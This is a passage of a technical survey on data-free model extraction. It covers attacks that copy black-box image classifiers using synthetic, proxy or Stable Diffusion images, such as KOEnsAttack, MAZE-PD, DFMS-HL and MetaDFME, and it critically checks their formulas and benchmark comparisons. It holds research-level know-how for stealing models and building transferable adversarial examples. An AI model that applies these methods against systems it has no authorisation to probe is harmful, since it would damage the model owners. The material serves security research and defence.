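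CaBaGE's memory partly makes up for this. When the memory for a class is full, CaBaGE is most likely to remove images with a low training loss. That loss compares each substitute's output with the target's recorded answer, so an image that both substitutes get wrong tends to stay, provided the attacker has already queried the target with it. With soft labels on CIFAR-100, CaBaGE's copy reached 75.96% accuracy, 1.56 points below its target.

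Later work has mostly refined this design. MetaDFME, the method in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, keeps the two substitutes and changes how the generator learns. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting theft of intrusion detectors for energy systems, still gives DisGUIDE and MAZE as its examples of data-free attacks.

### KOEnsAttack: moving the images themselves

Dual Students and DisGUIDE train the generator's weights to produce images on which the substitutes disagree. In *KOEnsAttack*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't fully explore the space of images, especially when the disagreement loss competes with other objectives. They train the generator for class diversity alone, then create disagreement by changing the pixels of each generated image. The target returns only hard labels, and the two substitutes differ in architecture (VGG-13 and Inception-v3)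 as well as in starting weights.

Each round of KOEnsAttack begins with a batch of images from the generator. The attacker averages the two substitutes' predictions for each image and updates the generator once to increase the entropy of the average. As printed, the formula computes each image's entropy and then averages over the batch, so it favors ambiguous images rather than the stated aim of an even spread of classes. It also favors disagreement. If one substitute is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is the maximum entropy for two classes. DisGUIDE's formula averages the predictions over the batch before computing the entropy, and a reimplementation of KOEnsAttack should probably do the same.

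Next, the attacker moves every image in small steps towards a point where the substitutes differ. Yang and colleagues define the discrepancy between them as a cosine similarity and give this update:

$$L_{dis}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(S_1(x_i),S_2(x_i)\big),\qquad x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L_{dis}\big)$$

The gradient step has the wrong sign. Its stated aim is to "maximize the predictive discrepancy", but adding the gradient of the cosine similarity makes the substitutes agree more. Cosine similarity falls as two outputs diverge. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is about 0.54. The plus should be a minus, or the loss should be one minus the cosine. The same error is in the printed algorithm, but the large gains in the experiments suggest that the code moves images in the right direction.

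With the sign corrected, this is the basic iterative method with a different loss. The formula doesn't limit how far an image can move, and no limit is necessary because a synthetic image doesn't have to pass for the original. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so a slight difference between the substitutes is enough for a full-sized step. If their outputs match exactly, though, the cosine is at its maximum, its gradient is zero and the image doesn't change. More steps gave a higher attack success rate but took longer.

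The attacker stores the moved images and trains both substitutes on batches from the store, using the target's labels. The loss for each batch is

$$L_{ens}=L_{ce}+\lambda\sum_i\big|\cos\big(M(S_1(x_i)),M(S_2(x_i))\big)\big|$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy of both substitutes against the target's label, and $M$ removes the logit of the labelled class and keeps the rest. The second term is lowest when the remaining logits are orthogonal, meaning that their cosine is zero. Suppose the target labels an image "cat" and both substitutes give "cat" a logit of 5. If their logits for dog and fox are (2, 1) and (1, −2), the penalty is zero, because 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0. The substitutes agree on the cat but give the other classes different scores. If both had (2, 1), the penalty would be at its maximum.

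Hard labels allow this because they give only the top class. The target also has scores for the other classes, however, and two substitutes with orthogonal scores can't both match them. Yang and colleagues accept this because they want adversarial examples that transfer, rather than the most faithful copy. They reason that if two substitutes resemble the target but differ as much as possible from each other, a perturbation that fools both will probably fool the target too. These two conditions conflict, so the best value of $\lambda$ has to be found by experiment. In their tests, the value made a large difference early in training and little by the end.

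The penalty can also fall without any change in the substitutes' predictions, because adding the same number to all of a network's logits changes the cosine but not the probabilities. For example, if two identical substitutes have logits (5, 2, 1), subtracting 5/3 from all three logits of the second changes its dog and fox logits to (1/3, −2/3). These are orthogonal to the first substitute's (2, 1), so the penalty drops to zero even though both substitutes still give the same answer for the image. Subtracting each network's mean logit before computing the cosine would prevent this.

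### Which part of KOEnsAttack does the work

Yang and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together. Their baseline has the same two substitutes and a generator trained for entropy, but it does not move the images or apply the penalty. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks, in percent.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.16 | 49.00 | 29.82 | 0.66 |
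| + orthogonality penalty | 85.72 | 55.44 | 36.60 | 1.31 |
| + moved images | 90.80 | 93.74 | 58.31 | 8.19 |
| + both | 92.07 | 95.44 | 60.48 | 15.22 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain comes from moving the images. This adds 44.7 points by itself, compared with 6.4 for the penalty alone, and adding the penalty to it gains only another 1.7. The experiment is close to one missing from the DFTA and IDEAL papers, which would add a search for disagreement to a generator trained for balance. Here the search roughly doubled the success rate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

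The result doesn't show that the disagreement has to be between two substitutes. Wang and colleagues also moved synthetic images with signed gradient steps, but towards the decision boundary of a single substitute. They gained only about four points, but this isn't comparable with KOEnsAttack's gain because their targets, networks and baseline were all different. Testing a version of KOEnsAttack that moves its images across one substitute's boundary, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the second substitute contributes.

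The penalty matters more on Tiny-ImageNet, where adding it to the moved images raised the targeted success rate from 8.19% to 15.22% and the untargeted rate from 64.54% to 78.23%. With 200 classes, a hard label leaves 199 logits unspecified, so the two substitutes can differ in many more ways without contradicting the target. CIFAR-10 also had little room for improvement, since the moved images had already brought its targeted success rate to almost 94%.

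## Borrowed images and pretrained generators

Most of the attacks described so far start from random noise and use millions of queries to learn to make useful images. Some researchers consider this handicap unnecessary, because anyone can download large collections of photographs, or an image generator already trained on them, and the target will label any image it receives. These researchers let the attacker use proxy data, meaning images from another source that stand in for the target's training data.

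### How similar the images have to be

Truong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use any available images as proxy data. They sent the target up to 50,000 different images from each of several datasets and trained a substitute on the target's soft labels. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in percent.

| Images sent to the target | CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | SVHN target (96.2% accurate) |
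|---|---|---|
| The target's own dataset | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | as above | 96.0 |
| SVHN | 66.6 | as above |
| MNIST | 37.2 | 89.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 84.1 |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the choice of images mattered greatly. CIFAR-100 probably worked so well because both datasets come from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. For the SVHN target, almost any images worked, even photographs without digits. Truong and colleagues conclude that similarity matters most when the task is complex. They also blended CIFAR-10 images with images from SVHN or MNIST, and the copy got worse as the share of CIFAR-10 fell.

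They present these results as a reason to work without proxy data, but the CIFAR-100 result is also a reason to use it. An attacker who stores the target's answers needs only one query per image, so 50,000 queries would be enough for a copy with 93.5% accuracy. DFME needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1% against a larger but equally accurate target.

Kariyappa and colleagues got a less accurate copy from the same pair of datasets. It reached 82.56% accuracy with CIFAR-100 images, compared with 92.26% for the CIFAR-10 target. Truong and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results. Kariyappa and colleagues also sent CIFAR-10 photographs to a classifier of German traffic signs, and the copy reached 89.86% accuracy. MAZE reached 88.31% on that target with about 600 times as many queries, 30 million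 in total.

### A hundred images from the training set

Kariyappa and colleagues also developed MAZE-PD, a version of MAZE for an attacker who has 100 images from the target's training set. The generator still seeks disagreement, using the same estimated gradients, but it also earns a reward for realistic images. The reward comes from a third network, the critic $D$, which gives each image a score and learns to score real images above synthetic ones. The largest possible gap between the two average scores is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two sets of images are:

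$$W=\max_{D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]\Big)$$

The formula requires that the score never change faster than the image does, since otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by multiplying its scores. A penalty on the critic's gradient enforces this limit. The generator then minimises

$$L_G=-\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)-10\,D(x).$$

The critic trains for ten steps in every iteration. These steps use no queries because they don't require the target's answers. The table gives the number of queries, in millions, needed to reach a normalized accuracy of 0.90.

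| Target's dataset | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | over 30 | 2.5 | over 12 times |
| SVHN | 1.25 | 0.675 | 2 times |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 | 1.25 | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 10 | 3 times |

These reductions are rough, because Kariyappa and colleagues tried only seven budgets, with none between 20 and 30 million. The FashionMNIST entry also conflicts with their main result, in which MAZE reached 0.91 at 30 million queries. MAZE-PD also improved the final copies, to between 0.97 and 1.0 of the target's accuracy.

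The generator was essential to this result. JBDA, an older attack that makes new queries by slightly altering its starting images, also had 100 real images but scored below 0.30 on three of the four targets.

An attacker may be unable to get images from a private training set, but the images they want to alter might work instead. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test images from outside the training set, though similar ones should help the critic in much the same way.

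### Starting from unrelated photographs or drawn shapes

DFMS-HL, the hard-label attack by Sanyal and colleagues, starts from proxy data that may be unrelated to the target's task. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network to imitate the proxy images, then uses a first copy of the target to adjust the generator to produce a more even spread of classes. Next, the attacker trains a new copy from scratch on the improved images, then alternates single training steps for the generator and the copy until the query budget runs out. The initial training of each copy uses 50,000 queries, and the alternating stage uses 8 million for CIFAR-10.

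The generator's loss has two terms:

$$L_G=\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)-\lambda H(\bar p)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that an image came from the proxy data, and $H(\bar p)$ is the same batch entropy that DFTA uses. The first term keeps the images close to the proxy data. The second balances the classes, and it raised accuracy by about six percentage points.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu tried photographs from 40 classes of CIFAR-100, such as bottles, furniture, flowers and trees, which include none of the animals and vehicles that make up CIFAR-10. They also tried ten of these classes alone, and 50,000 drawings produced by a short program. *Supplementary for Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes the program, which scatters triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses over a plain background, then blurs the image and shrinks it to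 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the copy's accuracy, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 target with 95.59% accuracy.

| Proxy data | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51 | 91.24 |
| 10 unrelated classes | 85.53 | 90.88 |
| 40 unrelated classes | 92.06 | 93.96 |

Photographs from ten classes were hardly better than drawn shapes, but photographs from 40 classes were much better, so variety may matter more than realism. Variety also helped the drawn shapes. Against a slightly less accurate target, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone 56.30%, and both together 85.92%.

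SVHN digits gave 84.83%, about the same as the drawings, but at most 66.6% in Truong and colleagues' test. The DFMS-HL generator starts from the digits but can move away from them as it learns to cover more classes. DFMS-HL also used about 160 times as many queries, so the two results don't show how much the generator contributed.

With 100 classes, real photographs were much more useful than shapes. After 10 million hard-label queries to a CIFAR-100 target with 78.52% accuracy, the substitute reached 72.83% starting from CIFAR-10 photographs but only 43.56% starting from shapes. DisGUIDE, which trains two substitutes and uses no images, later reported 62.04% with the same number of queries, so an attacker without photographs would do better with that method than with shapes.

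In DFMS-HL, the borrowed images mainly guide the generator. *STDatav2* (2025) gives them a larger part in training the substitute. It extends the attack by Sun and colleagues, which used borrowed photographs to train its discriminator, by training the substitute on both the photographs and the synthetic images. If the generator collapses to a few kinds of image, the photographs still give the substitute some variety. *STDatav2* also changes how the generator handles classes, with a "pseudo-class mapping" intended to keep the classes distinct without making the images within a class alike. It reports considerable gains over the first version on four datasets, but because both parts changed, the overall gain doesn't show how much the photographs added.

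### Images from Stable Diffusion

An attacker can also use a generator that someone else has trained. Stable Diffusion is a publicly available model that makes images from written descriptions. It starts with a latent code, a compressed grid of numbers, that is random noise. It removes the noise in steps, and a decoder then turns the code into an image. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023) were the first to use it to train a substitute, in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*.

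Class names alone made poor prompts for Stable Diffusion. It returned drawings, landscapes and pictures of text, and for some CIFAR-100 classes the target assigned fewer than 10% of the images to the prompted class. Shao and colleagues therefore select images before training. They send each image to the target once clean and once with a little noise, and keep it if the target's output barely changes. They store the latent codes of ten such images per class.

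The paper calls these images "member data", on the theory that a classifier is more stable on images from its own training set. But Stable Diffusion has just generated these images, so they weren't in the target's training set, and the test finds images that the target classifies with some confidence. As printed, the test doesn't check that the target's predicted class matches the prompt.

In the second stage, the attacker rotates, crops or partly erases the stored codes, or mixes two from the same class. Stable Diffusion turns each altered code into a new picture, guided by the class name. Altering the code works better than altering the picture, because Stable Diffusion fills in missing parts of a code but tends to reproduce blank areas in a picture. The target labels the new pictures, and the substitute trains on those labels.

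Shao and colleagues allowed 500,000 queries for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 3 million for Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives PGD success rates in percent, against a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for the other two datasets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-100, targeted | Tiny-ImageNet, untargeted | Tiny-ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
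| DaST | 49.40 | 41.60 | 26.41 | 20.04 | 27.08 | 19.88 |
| MAZE-PD | 78.99 | 41.99 | 44.44 | 24.65 | 45.46 | 23.55 |
| Latent code augmentation | 90.29 | 48.36 | 97.82 | 51.63 | 84.05 | 26.79 |

The gain is much smaller for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the remaining images that don't suit the target model, which leave a gap between it and the substitute.

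Most of the improvement comes from altering the codes. On CIFAR-100, untargeted BIM examples succeeded 60.85% of the time when the substitute learned from plain class-name prompts, and 65.51% when it learned from the selected images. Altering the codes raised the rate to 97.59%. Even the plain prompts did better than MAZE-PD, whose examples succeeded 36.45% of the time in the same comparison.

### A copy made without any queries

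Shao and colleagues report that selecting images in this way took 389 queries for CIFAR-10, less than 0.1% of the budget. Nearly all the rest went on training the substitute. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, object that the selection takes too many queries, but their own method saves queries in training the substitute.

The attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, generates 200,000 images and shrinks them to the target's input size. The attacker first trains the substitute on these images with the prompted classes as labels, which requires no queries to the target. The attacker then picks an equal number of images from each class, sends each to the target once, and trains the substitute further on the target's outputs.

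For a CIFAR-10 target with about 93.9% accuracy, the substitute reached 80.6% before the first query. The first 5,000 hard-label queries raised this by only about one percentage point, to 81.51%, so at that stage the substitute is more a separate classifier for the same ten classes than a copy of the target. After 200,000 queries it reached 87.86%. The target's answers contributed more on CIFAR-100, where the substitute's accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.51% after 150,000, compared with 79.89% for the target.

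Shi and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made with substitutes trained using 150,000 queries. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM attacks succeeded 70.79% of the time with hard labels and 98.68% with soft labels. DFTA, which they call TEBA, succeeded 55.43% and 56.83% of the time, respectively.

### What counts as data-free

All these attacks except MAZE-PD, which Kariyappa and colleagues describe as a partial-data attack, could be called data-free under a loose definition. Yang and colleagues, for example, define a data-free attack as one without access to the target's parameters or training data, which would let the attacker use any other photographs. Shao and colleagues say their attack qualifies because nobody trained or fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the target's training data.

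Beetham and colleagues say that even DFMS-HL's drawn shapes break the data-free setting. They argue that an attacker usually doesn't know how proxy data relates to the real training data, so a method that needs no proxy data should work on more targets. Sanyal and colleagues count the shapes as data-free because a program draws them without using any collected images. Their view is more useful for judging the threat because every attacker can draw the shapes, although the shapes do build in a guess that images show objects against a background.

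Using photographs is a bigger concession. Truong and colleagues point out that a model is often valuable because its training images were hard to collect, so suitable proxy images would be hard to find too. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* similarly objects that in practice the attacker may not know what the training data looks like. The traffic-sign result shows that unrelated photographs can work on a specialised target, but traffic signs have simple, standard designs. A classifier of rare medical scans or factory defects would be a harder test.

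Stable Diffusion has the same weakness. The attacker has to know the class names, and the generator has to be able to generate images of those classes. Shao et al. and Shi et al. tested only common subjects such as animals, vehicles and fruit.

The generator may also have learned the test classes during its own training. Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and the pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also came from the web. Even if LAION contains none of the same files, it certainly contains many cats and trucks. Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10 without querying the target, which shows how much of the task an attacker can get from Stable Diffusion alone. Shao and colleagues report no such figure, so we can't tell from their success rates how much the substitute learned from the target and how much it learned through the generator.

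### Comparisons on unequal terms

Several published comparisons give one side an advantage in data, queries or both. Shao and colleagues allowed MAZE-PD 500,000 queries on CIFAR-10, below the smallest budget in its original tests and a twentieth of what it needed there to reach a normalized accuracy of 0.90. DaST had the same budget and no images. Shi and colleagues compared accuracy after 5,000 queries, before DFME would have finished its third iteration. DFME's score of 10.51% is therefore weak evidence of how good its images eventually become.

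The comparison between DFME and the soft-label version of DFMS-HL is closer to fair. Both had 20 million queries, the same target and substitute architectures, and the same $\ell_1$ loss for the substitute. DFMS-HL reached 91.24% with only drawn shapes as extra material, compared with 88.10% for DFME.

An attacker without any images can match the diffusion method on CIFAR-10 with enough queries. DisGUIDE reported 87.93% accuracy with hard labels after 8 million queries, while Shi and colleagues reported 87.86% after 200,000, although DisGUIDE's target was slightly more accurate. On this task, which Stable Diffusion already covers well, the pretrained generator reduced the number of queries about 40-fold but did not produce a better copy.

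## Mode collapse, label imbalance and unstable accuracy

Zhang and colleagues designed DFTA to avoid training the generator and substitute against each other, which they say "inevitably leads to model collapse" however many queries the attacker sends. Other researchers keep the adversarial training and try to fix it. Both groups often use "collapse" loosely for four different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

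### Four ways for training to fail

In mode collapse, the generator makes only a few kinds of image. The disagreement objective allows this because it averages over the random inputs $z$. If $\ell(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G(z))\big] \le \max_x \ell(x),$$

and a generator that turned every $z$ into the single most disputed image would reach the maximum. The longer the generator trains against a fixed substitute, the closer it can get to this. The substitute then learns that image, and the generator moves on to another.

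Label imbalance means that the target assigns most of the synthetic images to a few classes. It can arise when disagreement is easiest to find in one class, since the generator is not rewarded for producing images of the others. Mode collapse and label imbalance can occur separately. A generator that produces only ten images, one per class, has collapsed even though its labels are balanced. Uniform noise never repeats, but Micaelli and Storkey's CIFAR-10 networks gave it mostly two labels.

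Label imbalance does not always harm the substitute. Truong and colleagues trained one on SVHN photographs from only five of the ten digit classes, using the target's soft labels, and it reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.3% when trained on all ten. Soft labels include probabilities for the missing digits, and SVHN is an easy task, so an attacker with hard labels or a harder task may lose more accuracy.

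Forgetting happens when the substitute stops matching the target on images it learned earlier. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (Binici, Pham and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to the alternating updates. Once the substitute matches the target on the current images, those images no longer produce disagreement, so the generator has to find others. Training on the new images then overwrites what the substitute learned from the old ones. In the paper's illustration, the target sorts points on a plane into red, green and blue classes. By the third epoch, a substitute trained only on the newest points had forgotten the green class. This can happen even if every batch is varied and balanced, because the forgetting is caused by how the batches change over time.

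Do, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* that forgetting is worse here than in an ordinary generative adversarial network, where the network that detects fakes also sees real images from a fixed distribution throughout training. A data-free student has no comparable fixed data to limit its forgetting.

The fourth problem is that accuracy on real images swings up and down during training. Forgetting can cause this, and so can a generator that jumps between equally good solutions. In an example from Do and colleagues, the teacher confidently puts an image in the first of three classes. The generator gets equally high disagreement whether the student is certain of the second class or the third, so it may switch between them from one update to the next. With 1,000 classes, there are at least 999 such solutions. A learning rate that is too high can also make accuracy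 swing, even when the images stay the same. Steady accuracy is not necessarily a good sign, because accuracy also stays steady when the substitute has nothing new to learn.

### What DFTA's training curves show

Zhang and colleagues reran DaST and DFME and plotted their losses. In the DaST run, both networks' losses oscillated sharply, accuracy hovered around 10%, and the attack success rate gradually fell. In the DFME run, the substitute's loss stayed close to zero while the generator's loss rose, and accuracy and success rate stalled at a low level. Zhang and colleagues attribute DaST's oscillation to inaccurate estimates of disagreement and conclude that DFME collapsed.

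DFME's two networks have the same loss with opposite signs, so a near-zero substitute loss and a rising generator loss are the same symptom. The generator had stopped finding images on which the substitute and target disagreed, although the substitute was still wrong about many real images. Mode collapse would explain this, but so would a generator that made varied images the substitute already handled well. Counting the target's labels and measuring how much the images differed would help distinguish these explanations, but the curves show only losses, accuracy and success rates.

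The runs may also have been too short. DFTA's default budget is 20,000 queries for MNIST and SVHN and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. DFME uses 1,792 queries per iteration, so 250,000 queries allow about 140 iterations, compared with about 11,200 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Truong and colleagues expected the substitute to give the generator little useful signal early in training, so we can't predict the final result from a poor result at this stage.

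Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that DFME recovers. With 4 million queries on CIFAR-10, its untargeted BIM examples succeeded 97.8% of the time, almost the same as DFTA's 98.0% after 60,000. (DFME's budget is 400 million in the paper's text, but 4 million in both the graph and its caption.) DFME's accuracy was still only 43.9%, against 61.9% for DFTA, but this is roughly what one would expect after 4 million queries, since it averaged 33.6% after 1 million and 74.5% after 10 million in Miura and colleagues' reruns. DaST also improved with more queries. Its BIM success rate on MNIST with soft labels rose from 29.56% at 20,000 queries to 58.55% at 10 million.

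Zhang and colleagues attribute these improvements to training that stabilises in its later stages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that collapse is inevitable. The experiments are good evidence that setting the generator against the substitute wastes queries at the start, but they do not show that this approach is bound to fail.

### Replaying old images

The usual remedy for forgetting is to store synthetic images with the target's predictions and train the substitute on them again. In MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues add ten such training steps to every iteration, which raised the substitute's accuracy by 7.3% on average across the four datasets. They also expect this replay to make the generator less likely to produce images similar to the old ones, because the substitute will still agree with the target on those.

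Results are more mixed in distillation, where the researchers have the teacher's weights. Binici and colleagues kept a memory of ten batches, which raised their student's accuracy from 91.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.3% to 92.9% on FashionMNIST, but lowered it from 95.4% to 95.0% on SVHN. On FashionMNIST, it mattered far more that they also rewarded the generator for images that the teacher responds to as it would to real ones. With these rewards and no memory, their student reached 92.3%, compared with 70.0% for Fang and colleagues' method, which rewards the generator only for disagreement. This supports part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. A generator rewarded only for disagreement may produce images far from the ones that matter, and a memory of its past output will not correct this. However, the extra rewards use the teacher's gradients and internal activations, so a black-box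 attacker cannot simply copy them.

*Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (2022) replaces the stored images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to make images like the earlier ones. Images from a standard autoencoder were poor substitutes. The teacher's average confidence on them was 14%, compared with 72% on the generator's new images, so the method needs a modified loss.

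Patel, Mopuri and Qiu (2023), in *Learning to Retain while Acquiring*, reimplemented both kinds of replay and proposed a different way to use the old images. The student takes a trial step on new images, and the loss on old images counts as it stands after that step:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{new}(\theta) + L_{old}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{new}(\theta)\big)$$

This favours updates that improve both losses over updates that improve one at the other's expense. The table compares the student's average percentage accuracy over the last fifth of training with its best at any point.

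| Training method | SVHN, late average | SVHN, best | CIFAR-10, late average | CIFAR-10, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 95.72 | 95.97 | 92.32 | 93.02 |
| Stored images | 81.67 | 94.11 | 92.31 | 93.03 |
| Stored images with the trial step | 95.59 | 95.88 | 93.09 | 93.73 |
| Autoencoder | 95.85 | 96.10 | 92.92 | 93.41 |

Ordinary replay of stored images did not help the student on CIFAR-10 and badly harmed it on SVHN. Do and colleagues saw a smaller drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 62.59% to 61.25%, when they used a memory. They traced the drop to the point where they cut the student's learning rate. The loss on the stored images jumped, and the student's steps were then too small to bring it back down.

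Their alternative is a second generator whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, so it changes more slowly. Training on images from both generators raised accuracy to 64.05%. In a black-box attack, this would require extra queries, a problem that does not arise in distillation. Images from the averaged generator are new, so each one needs a query. The same would be true of images from an autoencoder, but a stored image already has its answer.

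### How much class balance helps

DFTA addresses label imbalance with its class-balance loss, which is based on batch entropy. Removing this loss lowered the attack success rate from 99.26% to 93.78% on CIFAR-10, from 77.13% to 72.45% on SVHN, and from 94.36% to 90.16% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues say the drop occurs because the generator can produce a very skewed distribution of labels without it.

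The attack still worked well without it, perhaps because DFTA's random classes and fresh generators also limit imbalance. Balance might matter more in an attack that keeps one generator throughout and trains it on disagreement, but DFTA's ablation cannot test this because DFTA does not train its generators that way.

### MetaDFME: a generator that changes more slowly

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* illustrates unstable accuracy with a run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10. The substitute's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, even though DisGUIDE replays stored images during training. According to the paper, accuracy is unstable because the generator changes too much between iterations. The paper's proposed method, MetaDFME, limits how much the generator can change in each iteration.

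The attacker keeps one set of generator weights, $\theta$, from iteration to iteration. At the start of each iteration, the attacker copies them and trains the copy for $p$ steps against the current substitutes. These are the inner updates:

$$\theta^0=\theta,\qquad \theta^{k}=\theta^{k-1}-\alpha\nabla L_G(\theta^{k-1}),\qquad \hat\theta=\theta^{p}$$

The adapted copy, with weights $\hat\theta$, makes the images that the attacker sends to the target. The outer update then moves the permanent weights part of the way towards the copy, and the attacker discards the copy:

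$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\epsilon(\hat\theta-\theta)$$

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and the inner steps lower it to 0.90. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the permanent weight becomes 0.99. If the next iteration's inner steps raise it by 0.10, to 1.09, the permanent weight returns to 1.00. Changes that suit only one iteration tend to cancel, while changes shared by many iterations build up.

The generator's loss $L_G$ is the same as DisGUIDE's, so neither update needs any queries. The printed balance formula, like KOEnsAttack's, computes the entropy image by image, although the text describes the batch version. After the generator's update, the substitutes train as in hard-label DisGUIDE, first on new images and then on stored ones.

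MetaDFME's two-level structure comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a model can quickly adapt to new tasks. Ideally, the attacker would find the $\theta$ that gives the lowest $L_G$ after the inner steps. Computing the gradient of that loss would mean differentiating through those steps, which requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation. The outer update avoids this by using $\hat\theta-\theta$ in place of the gradient, as in an earlier algorithm called Reptile.

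The MetaDFME paper says that the permanent generator learns "meta-representations", patterns that useful synthetic images share throughout the attack, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows what these patterns are or whether every dataset has them. A simpler interpretation is that the permanent generator is a moving average, much like Do and colleagues' second generator, since the outer update can be written as $(1-\epsilon)\theta+\epsilon\hat\theta$. MetaDFME restarts from this average at every iteration, whereas Do and colleagues continue training the original generator without resetting it to the average.

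Anyone rebuilding MetaDFME has to decide how to apply the outer update. The formula moves the permanent weights by a fraction of the difference, but the paper also lists the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam rescales its steps, so it would initially move each weight by about 0.1. That is hundreds of times further than two inner steps would move it at the stated rate of 0.0001, so the outer update would hardly slow the generator down.

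MetaDFME and DisGUIDE had the same query budgets: 1.2 million for MNIST, 2 million for SVHN, and 10 million each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DFME had soft labels and two to three times as many queries. The table gives percent accuracy when the budget ran out, then the average over the last quarter of the budget with its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Target | DFME, final | DisGUIDE, final | MetaDFME, final | DisGUIDE, last quarter | MetaDFME, last quarter |
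|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.06 | 55.77 | 79.96 | 90.26 | 80.85 ± 1.90 | 90.41 ± 0.17 |
| SVHN | 96.48 | 86.25 | 95.40 | 95.66 | 95.22 ± 0.24 | 95.53 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.55 | 59.09 | 81.82 | 85.24 | 80.94 ± 0.73 | 82.95 ± 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.28 | 24.26 | 50.21 | 56.42 | 46.47 ± 0.78 | 55.54 ± 0.18 |

MetaDFME was more accurate on all four datasets, though barely on SVHN. It also learned faster, averaging 76.37% accuracy in the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget, compared with 61.20% for DisGUIDE.

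The confidence intervals understate the variation in accuracy that an attacker faces when stopping at a single moment, because they describe uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as the number of measurements grows. Accuracy was measured every 200 iterations, so each quarter of the CIFAR-10 run contains about 49 measurements. If the paper calculated the intervals in the usual way, individual measurements in the last quarter typically differed from the average by about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.2 for MetaDFME.

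A narrow interval can also come from slow learning. In the last quarter on CIFAR-100, DFME's interval was as narrow as MetaDFME's, at ±0.18, but its average accuracy was 23.35%. Fast learning widens the interval, because a steady rise in accuracy also counts as variation. This may be why MetaDFME had the wider interval in the first quarter on CIFAR-10 (±5.50 against ±3.48), though the paper suggests instead that the generator was still searching for common patterns.

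It is less clear that the averaging produced the improvement. With one inner step, MetaDFME's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.00%, slightly below DisGUIDE's 81.82%. Two steps gave 85.24% and five gave 83.22%. With one inner step, the outer update is an ordinary gradient step of a different size, so a result close to DisGUIDE's is expected. But the two-step version also trains its generator twice per iteration, while DisGUIDE trains its generator only once. Giving DisGUIDE a second ordinary generator step would show whether the extra training accounts for the gain.

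### Choosing a copy without test images

An attacker without real images cannot see the accuracy curve, so has no easy way to tell when to stop. The DisGUIDE example makes this risk look larger than it usually is. The 51.43% accuracy at 7.4 million queries was an unusually deep dip, since the average over the third quarter of the budget, which includes that point, was 73.40%.

Papers handle this problem in different ways. Truong and colleagues report the accuracy when the query budget runs out, as does *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, and MAZE's algorithm returns the copy it has at that point. Zhou and colleagues' stopping rule for DaST requires test images, as does the best-copy selection that Hong and colleagues criticised. Zhang and colleagues give the "best results" of rival attacks at 10 million queries, which probably favours the rivals. Binici and colleagues describe their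 main results as the highest accuracy the students reached, although they argue that a student should ideally be at its best when training ends.

Patel and colleagues warn that maximum accuracy can be misleading. Most of the students in their table peaked less than one point above their late average, but the one that replayed stored SVHN images peaked 12.4 points above its own. A best-checkpoint figure is therefore a fair guide only if the method is stable. For this reason, DaST's published accuracy deserves more caution than that of any other attack described here.

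Stopping at the end of a planned run is usually safer than stopping at a random point. MAZE and DFME both lower the learning rate during training, so the substitute changes less towards the end. The attacker has to fix the budget in advance to benefit from this.

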